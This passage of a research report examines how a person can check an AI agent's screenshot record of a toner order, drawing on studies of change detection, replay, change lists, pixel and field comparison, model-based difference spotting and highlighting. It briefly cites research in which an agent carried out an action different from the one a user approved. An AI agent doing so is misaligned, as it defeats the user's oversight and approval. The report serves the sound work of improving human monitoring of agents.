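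Asking for approval before each important action would create such a moment, but it might not give her the information she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. It also cites research in which the action a user approved differed from the one the agent carried out. In the toner order, a request to approve "Place order" would come at the right time, but if it didn't include the quantity, the manager could approve 21 cartridges without seeing the number.

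## Trials of replay and change lists on monitoring displays

A military operator who looks away from a map to answer a message must then work out what has changed on it. Researchers have tested two main aids, a replay of the period the operator missed and a written list of the changes. The replay is the closest experimental parallel to paging through an agent's screenshots.

### How often people miss changes on a map

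People struggle to identify changes even when they have few objects to watch. In a test on a simulated naval display with eight objects of interest, participants had to pick out the one that had changed. They needed at least two attempts on nearly a third of trials. On 15% of trials they chose wrongly three times, and their choices after that were no better than guesses.

Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, used a map system already in service with the US Army. Eighteen students watched a map that showed their own position and at most one other symbol, and reported any change they noticed. They noticed every time a symbol appeared or disappeared. When one vehicle symbol turned into another, they noticed more than 85% of the changes that involved the simplest symbol, but only 53% of the changes between the two detailed symbols. They also missed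 more than a quarter of the short moves near the edge of the map.

The change most like the wrong toner quantity was an increase in a counter of urgent messages. The students caught about 90% of these increases, but took almost eight seconds on average, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for the other kinds of change. They knew they had to watch this counter, and nothing was interrupting them.

The students also had to do small jobs on the same screen, such as sending a text message, in windows that covered parts of the map. When a symbol changed just as the last of these windows closed, they noticed the change less than half the time. They did much better on the same kinds of change when they had no other job to do, though the comparison involved only 11 changes, each shown to eight or nine students. A closing window hides the transient much as the blank in the flicker task does, and a page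 that reloads between two frames could do the same.

People are more likely to miss a change when others happen at the same time. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* (2008), people noticed 79.6% of changes that happened alone and 69.3% of those that happened together with two others. They noticed all three only 37% of the time. If noticing each change were independent of noticing the others, they would have noticed all three about 33% of the time, so noticing one change seems to have helped them little in noticing the rest.

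The students Durlach and Chen tested had never used the system before, and most of the experiments below also tested students or members of the public. Trained operators might do better, but these studies can't show by how much.

### Replay against a written list

In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John describe a 2003 experiment in which undergraduates watched for threatening changes among 13 or 40 simulated aircraft. Those who had only a map of the current situation correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence that they could do the task fell by 26% after they tried it.

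Other participants had CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a tool that detects changes automatically and lists each one in a table with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Clicking a row highlights that aircraft on the map. On the crowded map, people with CHEX identified changes 80% faster than people without it.

St. John, Smallman and Manes compared CHEX with replay in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005). They recruited 35 people, mostly from the general public, and divided them among five versions of the display. Each person watched about 50 aircraft near a ship in three 15-minute sessions.

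An average session contained 36 changes that participants were supposed to report. About half were aircraft crossing inward over one of three circles around the ship, and a quarter were new aircraft. The rest were changes that were harder to see, such as a sudden drop in altitude, a turn towards the ship or a departure from an air lane. To report a change, participants clicked on the aircraft and then on what had changed. They had to ignore friendly aircraft and any that were following an air lane.

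The screen went blank without warning five times per session, and people filled in a workload questionnaire each time. Three interruptions lasted 30 seconds and two lasted two minutes. The aircraft kept moving, so one or two changes happened during each short interruption and five or six during each long one.

One group had only the map and a panel of details about the aircraft they selected. A second group also had a replay button, which ran the map from the start of the last interruption to the present at 20 times normal speed. A third group had the CHEX list.

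| What people had | Changes reported | Time to report a change during live monitoring | Time to report a change from an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Map and replay | 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Map and CHEX list | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

The times leave out the interruptions themselves. (The one second may be a misprint. It would make people with the list about 75% faster overall than people with only the map, but St. John and colleagues give the difference as 57%.)

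In *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006), people with a replay button reported only half of the changes that happened while they were away. People with only a map missed up to 48%, so they also caught about half. Being able to replay the missed minutes didn't help people find more changes, and it made them slower.

The other two groups saw red triangles on the map marking aircraft that had changed, and heard a popping sound. One of these groups saw the triangles only during a replay, and reported nearly 80% of the changes. The other group had no replay, and each triangle stayed until the person reported the change. This group missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because the triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and people often guessed.

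A reviewer of screenshots would have a similar problem with a mark on the quantity box in frame 15. The mark would show that something in the box had changed, but the reviewer would have to remember the earlier quantity or page back to find it. A row in a change list that read "quantity changed from 12 to 21" would give both values.

The list contained every change that people were supposed to report and nothing else, so they could do most of the task by working through the rows. This makes the list's perfect score less impressive. The experiment shows that people can use a complete and accurate list, but it doesn't show that software can produce one.

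### Why people like replay

At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption replays in six seconds. In that time, five or six important changes go by while dozens of other aircraft move around the map. People could watch the replay again. Although each session had only five interruptions, the group with plain replay used it 31 to 34 times per session and the group with triangles used it 40 to 46 times. Neither group used it less as the sessions went on.

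St. John and colleagues attribute this to "naive realism", the belief that a display works best when it looks like the real thing. A replay is familiar from video, and it lets people watch a change happen instead of working out from the current map that something changed, but they still have to notice it. Most people overestimate how well they notice changes, so they will also overestimate how much a replay helps them.

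The counts of button presses are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. Participants could not choose between replay and the list, so they may have kept pressing the button because it was the only help they had. St. John and colleagues also report an impression that replay appeals to users and many interface specialists, but they call it anecdotal.

Replay would have less of a disadvantage in a screenshot review. The aircraft kept moving while people watched a replay, so each replay took time away from the live map and in effect lengthened the interruption. An agent's session is already over, so the office manager can spend ten minutes on frame 15 without missing new events. She can also stop, which the plain replay didn't let people do. But people missed about half of the changes even though the replay had shown them, and that result matters more for her.

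### Jumping from event to event

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, thought that the 2005 experiment might not have tested replay fairly. They objected that the tool didn't highlight particular events or let people choose which ones to watch. The version with triangles did highlight particular events, but neither version let people choose which ones to watch.

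They built a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat or a drone changing its route. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map as it had looked at that moment, with the relevant object in green. This is much like opening a single frame from an agent's session. The other version could also play back any chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, with six breaks of roughly two minutes in another room. Those with either of two versions of a timeline detected 90% of the events that happened during the breaks, compared with 75% for those without one. In complicated situations, people who could only jump between still pictures tended to recover faster than people who could also play an animation, probably because they didn't have to sit through the time between events.

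Each version had only about three students, so these results are only suggestive. Scott and colleagues report that the timeline significantly improved simple decisions, but the *p*-value was 0.102, which is above even their lenient threshold of 0.1.

The icons may also have helped more than the pictures. People usually looked along the timeline first and opened the old map only when something needed explaining, so the icons worked as a change list. Without them, people would have had to find the right moment themselves, as someone reviewing 40 unlabelled frames has to. Several people also found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets to make decisions, and used the icons for routine changes in a drone's status only to fill in a report afterwards.

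In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) tested a simpler timeline with 12 people who played the commander of a drone team. Those with the timeline tended to make better decisions after an interruption, especially in complicated situations, but took longer to resume the task. The delay was mainly among participants training as military officers. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a study in which people with an event timeline recovered faster and more accurately.

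### When finding changes is only part of the job

People in the 2005 experiment only had to find changes, but operators usually have other work as well. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested whether CHEX would still help when people had other work to do.

In their first experiment, 51 students defended a ship in a simulation with up to ten aircraft on the screen. They had to judge from five pieces of information whether each aircraft was hostile, work out how soon the hostile ones would reach the ship, and fire missiles at them. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless became hostile. About half the students had a CHEX list beside the radar.

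| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Mental load, rated from 1 to 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The difference in misses could easily be due to chance, but the difference in mental load was statistically significant. Hostile aircraft also hit the ship more often when students had the list. So the list didn't help with its intended job and seems to have made another part of the work worse.

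Eye tracking showed that students spent only 2.4% of their time looking at the list, but those who had it were more likely to look at a critical change and fail to act on it. Vallières and colleagues suggest that having one more thing to monitor left students with too little attention to take in what they saw. The way they defined looking may also explain some of the difference. They counted any glance within 50 pixels of either the aircraft or its row in the list, so a student reading a neighbouring row could count as having looked at the change.

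The second experiment used the same simulation and list, but its 39 new students only had to report critical changes. This time, students with the list missed significantly fewer changes, found them faster and rated their mental load lower. They spent 11.5% of their time looking at the list and used it for almost half of their aircraft selections.

Vallières and colleagues conclude that CHEX helps people who have attention to spare but can hinder those who don't. However, the experiments differed in more than the number of tasks. In the first, a student who noticed that an aircraft had changed still had to check its details and decide whether it was now hostile. In the second, the computer made that decision and displayed the answer when the student clicked on the aircraft. The list may therefore have helped less in the first experiment partly because students had more to do after noticing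 a change.

The miss rates in the first experiment are probably also too low. The researchers counted a change as detected if the student did anything to that aircraft within 15 seconds, and a student might have clicked on it for some other reason. Such clicks could have hidden a small benefit of the list, but they wouldn't explain the extra hits on the ship.

The list also contained much more than the one from 2005. It recorded every change, and each four-minute scenario had 25 unimportant changes and eight critical ones. It made no sound when it added a row. Students who had only one job managed well with this list despite the clutter, but clutter probably matters more to someone who can only glance at the list occasionally.

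Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, tested how a similar change table affects people after an interruption. They gave 62 students a version of the same ship-defence job and interrupted half of the scenarios for 24 seconds with questions about the mission. Students with the table took 2.6 seconds to make their first click afterwards, compared with 2.1 seconds for students with no aid. Those with the table also rated their mental load and time pressure higher, and tended to destroy hostile aircraft later, though that last difference wasn't statistically reliable.

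Half a second matters little to someone checking a toner order. The experiment also could not test the table's main benefit, because no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it. It measured the table's drawbacks when people have missed nothing important, as when a reviewer checks a session in which the agent made no mistakes.

### From aircraft to form fields

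In all these experiments the screen kept changing while people worked, and in several a late response put a simulated ship or convoy at risk. The office manager has no such deadline. She is more like the students in the second Vallières experiment, who benefited from the list, if she sits down only to check the toner session, and more like those in the first if she checks it between phone calls.

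Changes to aircraft symbols and form fields also happen against different backgrounds. The symbols on a radar map move slowly all the time, so viewers have to pick out an important turn from dozens of unimportant movements. Most of a form stays still until the page reloads, and then several fields can change at once. It isn't clear whether changes are harder to notice on the map or in the form.

The biggest difference is in deciding what belongs on the list. Smallman and St. John deliberately left open how software should detect important changes, and their experiments used preset rules, such as reporting any unknown aircraft that came within 50 miles. St. John and Smallman suggest that simple "trip wires" of this kind would often be enough, but acknowledge that people may trust automatic detection too much or too little.

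A trip wire for the toner session could report any field that changes when the agent hasn't typed in it. It would catch error (a), the changed quantity, but miss error (b), because the agent chose the wrong payee itself, and error (c), because the ticked box never changes.

A list of every change would include the payee, but its row would look just like the rows for fields the agent had filled in correctly.

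## How a screenshot viewer shows or hides a difference

Even without a change list, how a screenshot viewer switches between frames affects what people notice. Nobody seems to have compared viewers for agent screenshots, so most of the advice below about viewers is inferred from experiments on other kinds of pictures.

### Swapping one frame for the next

Suppose a reviewer presses the right arrow key to go from frame 14 to frame 15. If the new frame replaces the old one instantly and in exactly the same position, only the parts that differ change on the monitor, so the transient from those parts can draw the reviewer's attention. Astronomers relied on this in the blink comparator, which switched the view back and forth between two photographs of the same patch of sky. Anything that had moved between photographs seemed to jump.

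Hughes, Caplovitz and colleagues (2012), in *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification*, measured what people notice in a single swap of this kind. Nine observers stared at the centre of a ring of 18 coloured shapes for half a second. A second ring replaced the first with no gap, and on three-quarters of trials one shape had a new form, a new colour or both. The observers noticed 93.1% of the changes and reported a change on fewer than 0.4% of the trials that had none. When they noticed a change, they nearly always knew where it was.

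Participants correctly identified the new item 77.9% of the time but the old item only 18.5% of the time, when guessing would have given about 7%. After a clean swap, a reviewer would therefore probably look at the quantity box but not know what it used to hold.

The shapes were also about seven times as wide as a digit in a typical form. A changing digit produces a much weaker transient, and the reviewer may be looking at another part of the page. Zooming in would help, as long as the viewer doesn't reset the zoom at every frame. *Timelapse*, a program for finding animals in wildlife photographs, keeps the zoom and position fixed while the user flips between pictures with the arrow keys. *Design patterns for wildlife‐related camera trap image analysis* reports that small moving animals "pop out" this way, but it describes the program's design, not a trial of it.

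Some radiologists want to do the same with brain scans. *Radiographic Response Assessment Strategies for Early-Phase Brain Trials in Complex Tumor Types* calls the usual side-by-side comparison "flawed or at least suboptimal" and proposes turning a patient's scans into a flipbook. It stresses that the scans have to be aligned first, or the whole head would seem to move.

### What gets in the way

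A viewer can easily make a difference harder to see when it swaps frames. If it shows a grey rectangle while fetching frame 15 from a server, it recreates the flicker task, in which even a 40-millisecond blank slowed people down. Loading the neighbouring frames in advance should avoid this. Fading or sliding between frames could also weaken the transient or create new ones all over the page.

Scrolling is harder to deal with. If the agent scrolled down 300 pixels between two frames, every line of text jumps, and the one number that changed doesn't stand out. A small shift can have the same effect, as when a new "delivery charge" line in frame 15 pushes the rest of the cart down by 30 pixels. Between frames 22 and 23 the agent leaves the shop for the bank, so hardly anything in one frame corresponds to anything in the other.

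A page reload that hides a change from someone watching the agent live can leave it visible to someone reviewing screenshots. The live viewer might see the cart go white and come back, but the saved frames leave out the white moment. If the quantity box is in the same place in frames 14 and 15, switching directly between them would restore the transient, the brief flicker where the number changes, that the live viewer missed.

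People also miss changes that happen while their eyes are moving. A reviewer who clicks a "next" button in the corner of the window will often look at the button, and may still be looking at it or moving their eyes back when the frame changes, so arrow keys are probably better.

Even with a perfect swap, the delivery address and the total also change in frame 15 and compete with the quantity for the reviewer's attention.

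### Side by side, stacked or overlaid

Poom and Fällmar (2022) compared four layouts in *Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images*. Their pictures were cloudy grey patterns that resemble medical scans. One picture in each pair had an extra smudge about two centimetres wide, which nobody could find by looking at that picture alone. Thirty people searched 30 pairs in each layout, for up to 30 seconds per pair, and then clicked where they had seen a difference.

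| Layout | Found nothing in 30 seconds | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One above the other | 6% | 43% |
| Side by side | 7% | 23% |
| Alternating, with a 200 ms blank | 2.4% | 19% |
| Alternating, with no blank | 0% | 0.3% |

The total includes trials in which people said they had found the difference but clicked more than a centimetre from its centre. In most of these trials they probably hadn't properly seen the difference, because the same people almost never clicked in the wrong place when the pictures alternated without a blank. In some, they may have seen the smudge and clicked carelessly.

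The block with no blank always came last and used the same 30 pairs, so people had already practised on them three times. But practice is unlikely to explain a fall from 19% to 0.3%. The gap between showing the pictures side by side and alternating them with a blank could be due to chance, but people took about nine seconds to find the smudge side by side and about six when the pictures alternated.

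People did worst when the pictures were stacked vertically, and 12 of the 30 did reliably worse that way than with the pictures side by side. A few were no better than chance. Poom and Fällmar suspect that people move their eyes less precisely up and down than from side to side.

Unlike the grey clouds, form fields can be read. A reviewer with both frames in view can read "12" on the left and "21" on the right without having to remember a shape. This should make side-by-side viewing more useful for screenshots than it was for the clouds, provided the reviewer thinks to check that field. Side-by-side viewing also makes text smaller. To fit two 1,920-pixel-wide frames next to each other on a monitor of that width, the viewer has to halve the width and height of each, which shrinks a digit from 8 by 14 pixels to 4 by 7.

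An overlay puts both frames in the same place at the same time. One version makes the upper frame half transparent, so unchanged text looks normal and the quantity becomes an unreadable mixture of 12 and 21. Another subtracts one frame from the other, which leaves everything black except the differences. *Timelapse* offers this second kind and lets users switch back to the ordinary picture with one key. That seems sensible, because a difference image shows where to look but is hard to read. Poom and Fällmar didn't test overlays, and apparently no experiment has compared them with the other layouts.

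### What one masked flip reveals

When something hides the transient, the reviewer has to search, and people can watch only about four items at once. A rough calculation shows how much a flip is worth in that case. Suppose a page has 40 visible items, one of them changes, and the reviewer can track four or five of them (4.5 on average) across each flip:

chance of noticing in one flip = 4.5 / 40 ≈ 11%

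chance of noticing in ten flips = 1 − (1 − 0.1125)¹⁰ ≈ 70%

The ten flips are between the same two frames, back and forth. Someone who pages straight through the session gets only one.

This assumes that the reviewer always notices a change in an item they are tracking, that every item is equally likely to be tracked, and that the reviewer chooses new items to track at each flip, regardless of earlier choices. The last two assumptions are unrealistic, because most people are likely to keep going back to whatever interests them.

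Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of tracking each of eight interesting items, such as the product name and the total, and about a 1.6% chance of tracking each of the other 32. They still track 4.5 items per flip on average. After ten flips, they would almost certainly have noticed a change to an interesting item, but would have only about a 15% chance of having noticed a change to one of the others. Averaged over all 40 items, the chance is 32%, compared with 70% in the simpler calculation.

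More flipping therefore helps most with items the reviewer was already going to check.

### Comparing pixels

Software can compare every pixel in both frames, but it has to align them first. If the page has scrolled down by 300 pixels, the software has to compare each point in the second frame with the point 300 pixels lower in the first. Otherwise, it will count nearly all the text as different.

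Next, the software subtracts the colour of each pixel in one frame from the colour of the matching pixel in the other. On a grey scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a pixel that changes from white background to part of a black digit differs by 255, while an unchanged pixel differs by 0. The software then ignores differences below a threshold. *SnapshotAssertions*, part of the documentation for the popular website-testing tool Playwright, gives a default threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some libraries, such as pixelmatch, also detect the blended pixels that smooth the edges of letters, because these can vary slightly even when the text is the same.

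Finally, the software groups neighbouring changed pixels into regions and draws a box around each. This last step matters a great deal for small errors. Without it, the only result is a score for the whole frame, and a digit barely affects that score:

8 × 14 = 112 pixels

112 / (1,920 × 1,080) ≈ 0.005% of the frame

When the number in the quantity box changes from 12 to 21, both digits change, which alters at most about 0.01% of the screenshot's pixels. A clock that goes from 09:59 to 10:00 changes four digits. Replacing a 300 by 250 pixel advertisement changes up to 75,000 pixels, more than 300 times as many as in the quantity box. A viewer that ranked frames by the number of changed pixels would therefore list the advertisement change first.

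A limit set for the whole frame can hide the error. Playwright lets testers set the share of pixels that may differ before a test fails. A 1% limit would allow more than 20,000 pixels to change, enough for about 185 digits. A limit of 27 pixels, an example in Playwright's documentation, would probably catch the new quantity, but it would also catch the clock.

Such cut-offs are common. *ViBR* (2026), which presents a system for reproducing software bugs from screen recordings, compared a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both pictures and text) with methods that calculate a similarity score for the whole image. The task was to judge whether pairs of app screens were in the same working state, and the similarity methods counted any pair scoring at least 0.95 as the same. That cut-off may be fine for recognising which screen an app is on, but screenshots of two carts that differ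 only in their quantities would share more than 99.98% of their pixels.

### Too many differences

Grouping pixels into regions puts a separate box around the quantity, but also one around every other change. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) built a test with 9,906 pairs of web page screenshots. Most pairs contained a change that a tester would want to know about, such as a missing button or a different price. The rest contained a trivial change, such as a slight shift in spacing. Plain pixel comparison flagged every change in the test set, important or trivial. With a threshold and some tolerance for smoothed edges, it still flagged 97.9% of the important changes and correctly ignored only 6.7% of the trivial ones.

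The four models trained on examples did much better in that comparison, ignoring 86% to 97% of the trivial changes while still reporting 94% to 96% of the important ones. These figures count a change as reported even if the model described it wrongly, and each pair of screenshots contained only one change. The researchers shrank every screenshot to 512 by 512 pixels to save computing power, which would reduce an 8-pixel-wide digit on a 1,280-pixel-wide page to about three pixels wide.

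Someone also has to decide which differences are trivial. The *Beyond Pixel Diffs* list classes a new price or count as important but a new username, date or counter as noise. This is risky for the toner order because a quantity could be classed as either a "count" or a "counter", and the date of a payment matters to the person paying.

When programmers change a website's code, the tools that inspired this test compare new screenshots with earlier ones that somebody has approved. Agent sessions have no such approved screenshots. In *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) analysed 189 problems that programmers discussed after these comparisons. The most common was a shifted layout, with 42 cases, while only five involved changed wording. In another five, people could see little or no difference between the pictures,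 so software can find changes that people miss even when they are looking for them.

Because someone approved the earlier screenshot, any difference from it needs an explanation. Nobody has approved frame 14 as a model for frame 15, and the agent is supposed to change things. A better baseline might be last month's order from the same supplier, if the manager checked it. Comparing the two payment forms could reveal a new payee or a newly ticked box. This would work only for routine jobs, and any error in last month's order would become part of the baseline.

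### Comparing fields by name

Instead of comparing pixels, software can read the page and compare its contents. It can recognise the text in a screenshot, or it can use the page's own list of buttons, boxes and labels if the agent's software saved one. It then matches each value to its label, looks for the same label in the next frame, and reports any value that is different:

| Field | Frame 14 | Frame 15 |
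|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 12 | 21 |
| Delivery address | (empty) | 8 Mill Lane |
| Total | £540 | £951 |

The £6 delivery charge is one of the invented amounts here. The table gives all three rows equal space, however many pixels changed, and scrolling doesn't affect it as long as the field is visible in both frames. Like a change list, it also shows the old value.

Software can match the fields incorrectly. A cart with two products may have two boxes labelled "Quantity", and software that mixes them up will report changes that never happened. A field that has scrolled out of view may look like one that has disappeared. The software also has to determine whether the page is the same. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a system that shortens the description of the screen that an agent receives, first checks whether two consecutive observations show the same screen. If they do, it treats newly appeared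 elements as possible pop-up windows. If they don't, it looks for keywords instead, because there is nothing to compare.

### The three toner errors

Both methods would catch the wrong quantity in principle, but neither is much use for the other two errors.

| Error | Comparing pixels | Comparing fields |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 12 becomes 21 | A small box in frame 15, among larger ones | "Quantity: 12 → 21" |
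| (b) Wrong payee | A box around the payee field in frame 27 | "Payee: (empty) → Northgate Office Services" |
| (c) Ticked "repeat monthly" box | The whole form is new in frame 24, and the tick never changes afterwards | No change to report after frame 24 |

The wrong payee looks like any correctly filled field, as it does in a change list. When the payment form first opens, software could list every field as new, including "Repeat monthly: ticked", but it would mark that row the same way as the others.

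To find these two errors, software would have to compare the frames with the manager's instruction and work out what it implies.

### Asking a model to compare the frames

A vision-language model can attempt this because it can read the instruction as well as look at the frames, but it must first detect the relevant detail. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on 3,900 pairs of web page screenshots that differed in one respect, such as the text, the line spacing or the roundness of a corner. The models had to list any differences without hints. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 40.7% of the changes, and no model found more than 23% of the subtlest third.

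Many of these changes would not matter to someone checking an order. Replaced text was easier to find, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 70.3% of those changes. Across the 13 kinds of change, the number of pixels that changed had almost no correlation with how often the models noticed (−0.08). The models often missed large changes in line spacing but could notice small changes in wording. So a model may notice a new quantity that would barely affect a pixel score.

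In the best cases, the models also rarely reported a change that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each did so in only 0.4% of 500 identical pairs. The newer models both companies have since released may well find more of the real changes.

The form of the question also seems to matter. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) asked models to pick, from four options, the one that described a real difference between two images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly chose "no difference" on 1.6% of questions, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash on 0.5%, and smaller models on 25% to 43%. The low rates aren't directly comparable with the *DiffSpot* results, because the images were different and a model that avoided "no difference" could still pick a wrong description. A list of possible differences also shows the model where to look, as the cue words did for people in the flicker task, but an agent's session doesn't come with such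 a list.

More recent tests suggest that vision remains a weakness even in the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

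The questions aren't a fair sample of everyday reading, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. The questions also don't require models to compare screenshots. Consistency still matters in a long trace, though. A model that read the quantity correctly 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would have only about a 30% chance of reading it correctly in 40 frames in a row. Each isolated misreading could also create two false changes, one when the number seems to change and another when it seems to change back.

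One way to reduce this risk is to have ordinary software find the differences and a model interpret them. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) did this for programs such as the Firefox browser. It ran the same steps in the old and new versions of a program and marked where the screenshots differed. A model then judged whether each difference fitted the stated purpose of the code change. The system found 26 previously unknown problems, though the programmers later said two were intended behaviour. Testing a code change took 55 minutes and cost about $6 on average.

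In the toner session, the manager's instruction could replace the stated purpose. A model given "order 12 cartridges" and a marked change from 12 to 21 should easily see the problem. It could also compare the marked payee with the name in the instruction. But the "repeat monthly" box would have no mark, so the model would have to notice the tick unaided.

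## Trials of highlighting and the fate of unmarked errors

A person checking the payment form would also have to notice the tick without a mark, and marks elsewhere on the page could make that less likely. Researchers have tested highlighting on web pages, control panels and medical scans, though not on its own in agent screenshots. (The Magentic-UI studies always combined it with other aids.)

### Highlighting changes on web pages

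DiffIE, a browser add-on from Microsoft Research, highlighted text that was new or altered since the user's last visit to a web page, but not text that had moved or disappeared (Teevan, Dumais and colleagues, *Changing How People View Changes on the Web*, 2009). To mark a deletion, it would have had to add something to the page. Moves are hard to interpret because a new story at the top of a news page pushes every other story down without really changing them, whereas in a list of bestsellers the order matters. If a viewer for agent screenshots followed the same rules, it would not highlight the disappearance of a product from the cart.

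To save space and protect privacy, DiffIE stored a short code calculated from each block of text instead of the text itself, so it could detect that a block had changed but not which word. By default it ignored secure pages, which today would exclude practically every shop and bank website.

Eleven Microsoft employees used DiffIE for at least two weeks, and the researchers interviewed nine of them. During the interviews, these nine reopened 76 pages, 33 of which had changed. They had a positive experience with the highlighting on 20 of the changed pages, a neutral one on six and a negative one on seven. Most people said that DiffIE sometimes or often highlighted too much. One dreaded her first visit to a news site each morning because everything would be coloured in. Highlighting would colour in the payment form in frame 24 in much the same way.

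In a second study, *A Longitudinal Study of How Highlighting Web Content Change Affects People's Web Interactions*, Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2010) surveyed 30 employees before they installed DiffIE and again after a month. Their average rating of how often they noticed unexpected changes rose from 2.63 to 3.07 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

This is weak evidence that highlighting helps people notice more. The study had no comparison group, relied on people's own impressions, and did not record which changes they missed. The pages participants visited also changed more often as the month went on. Among the 17 people who let the researchers log their browsing, 21.5% of revisited pages had changed in the first week and 32.4% in the last. People who come across more changes will probably notice more of them, with or without highlighting.

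The survey is more informative about which changes people want marked. Respondents valued DiffIE most for finding unexpected but important changes (3.80 out of 5) and least for unexpected but unimportant ones (2.80). One complained that it highlighted today's date on pages that display it. A screenshot viewer might similarly put a box around the clock.

### A trail that shows the old setting

The marks that Baudisch, Tan and colleagues (2006) tested in *Phosphor* show a setting's previous value, unlike DiffIE's highlights. For example, when a slider moves, a green trail leads back to its old position and fades over a few seconds.

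In the first experiment, 12 students watched a simulated colleague change six of the 40 sliders, tick boxes and drop-down lists in a window, sometimes with trails and sometimes without. After a four-second pause, when any trails had faded, the students tried to undo the changes.

Participants typically took 7.17 seconds with trails and 9.35 seconds without. They made about 3.1 errors either way, whereas someone who undid nothing would have made six. All 12 preferred the trails, and on average they agreed that these helped them remember more changes, although the error counts don't show this. Baudisch and colleagues think the task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference in errors, and they attribute the extra speed to greater confidence. The new interface for Magentic-UI may have had a similar effect, since people who accepted wrong answers were more confident with it.

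The trails might help more in a screenshot viewer, which could leave them on screen for as long as the reviewer wanted. The students had to rely on memory, so some of their errors may have come from forgetting changes they had noticed.

A second experiment measured the effect of irrelevant trails. Twelve people checked whether an icon had moved to the right folder. They took 0.65 seconds when only that icon moved and 0.80 seconds when two others moved as well. The 0.15-second delay is trivial, but just two extra trails caused it, and several people found them distracting.

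### What happens to unmarked targets

Medical researchers have tested marks more rigorously, because they can use scans in which they already know where the disease is. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a scan that may show disease. Ideally, the marks would help radiologists find more cancers without affecting how they search the rest of the scan.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, found that marks affect the rest of the search. They taught 24 people to recognise a particular type of cancer and showed each of them 5,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained it. Of those 100, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box.

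People missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. When there was no box, they missed about 25% of the cancers, significantly more than a separate group who searched similar mammograms with no marking system. The marking system therefore made people worse at finding the cancers it didn't mark.

Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the marks. But their participants had some reason to rely on them, as the numbers of mammograms show:

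cancers among images with a box = 80 / 1,250 = 6.4%

cancers among images without a box = 20 / 3,750 ≈ 0.5%

An image with a box was 12 times as likely to contain a cancer as one without, and the researchers had told people that a box would most likely highlight the cancer if there was one. It therefore made sense for people to spend less effort on unmarked images, even though that meant missing some cancers. When marks usually point to real targets, targets are rarer in the unmarked images, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

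Other experiments found the same pattern with different targets. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2012 report by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe that people searching for a T among Ls missed it more often when it was unmarked. In 2001, Yeh and Wickens reported that marks helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. That result is especially relevant to the "repeat monthly" box, which is unmarked and unexpected.

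Most of the images people viewed in Kunar and colleagues' experiment had nothing wrong in them. A reviewer who checks the toner session because something already seems wrong might search the unmarked parts more carefully.

### Looking first without marks

One possible remedy is to hide the marks until the person has searched the image. Kunar (2022) tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty people searched two sets of 1,000 mammograms, and one in ten images contained a cancer. The marks appeared with the image in one set, while in the other people first gave a verdict without marks, then saw the image again with any marks and could revise it.

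Participants missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared immediately and 21% when they looked for cancers before the marks appeared. But for cancers that had a mark in the right place, looking first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that participants who had already decided there was no cancer found it easier to dismiss the mark.

These averages also give a rough estimate of how many of the other cancers people found. The lower figure in each range applies if every cancer counted equally in the overall average, and the higher figure applies if correct, wrong and absent marks each counted for a third.

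| Mark on the cancer image | Found, marks shown at once | Found, marks shown after a first look |
|---|---|---|
| In the right place | 94% | 89% |
| In the wrong place or absent | 37% to 60% | 64% to 74% |

People were worst at finding cancers in images with no mark, and looking first made no significant difference there. The improvement came mainly from images with a mark in the wrong place, and some of it may not be real, because people only had to press a key to say whether a cancer was present. Someone who mistook healthy tissue inside the box for a cancer would have got credit for finding the real one elsewhere. Kunar acknowledges this problem and recommends that future experiments ask people to point to the cancer.

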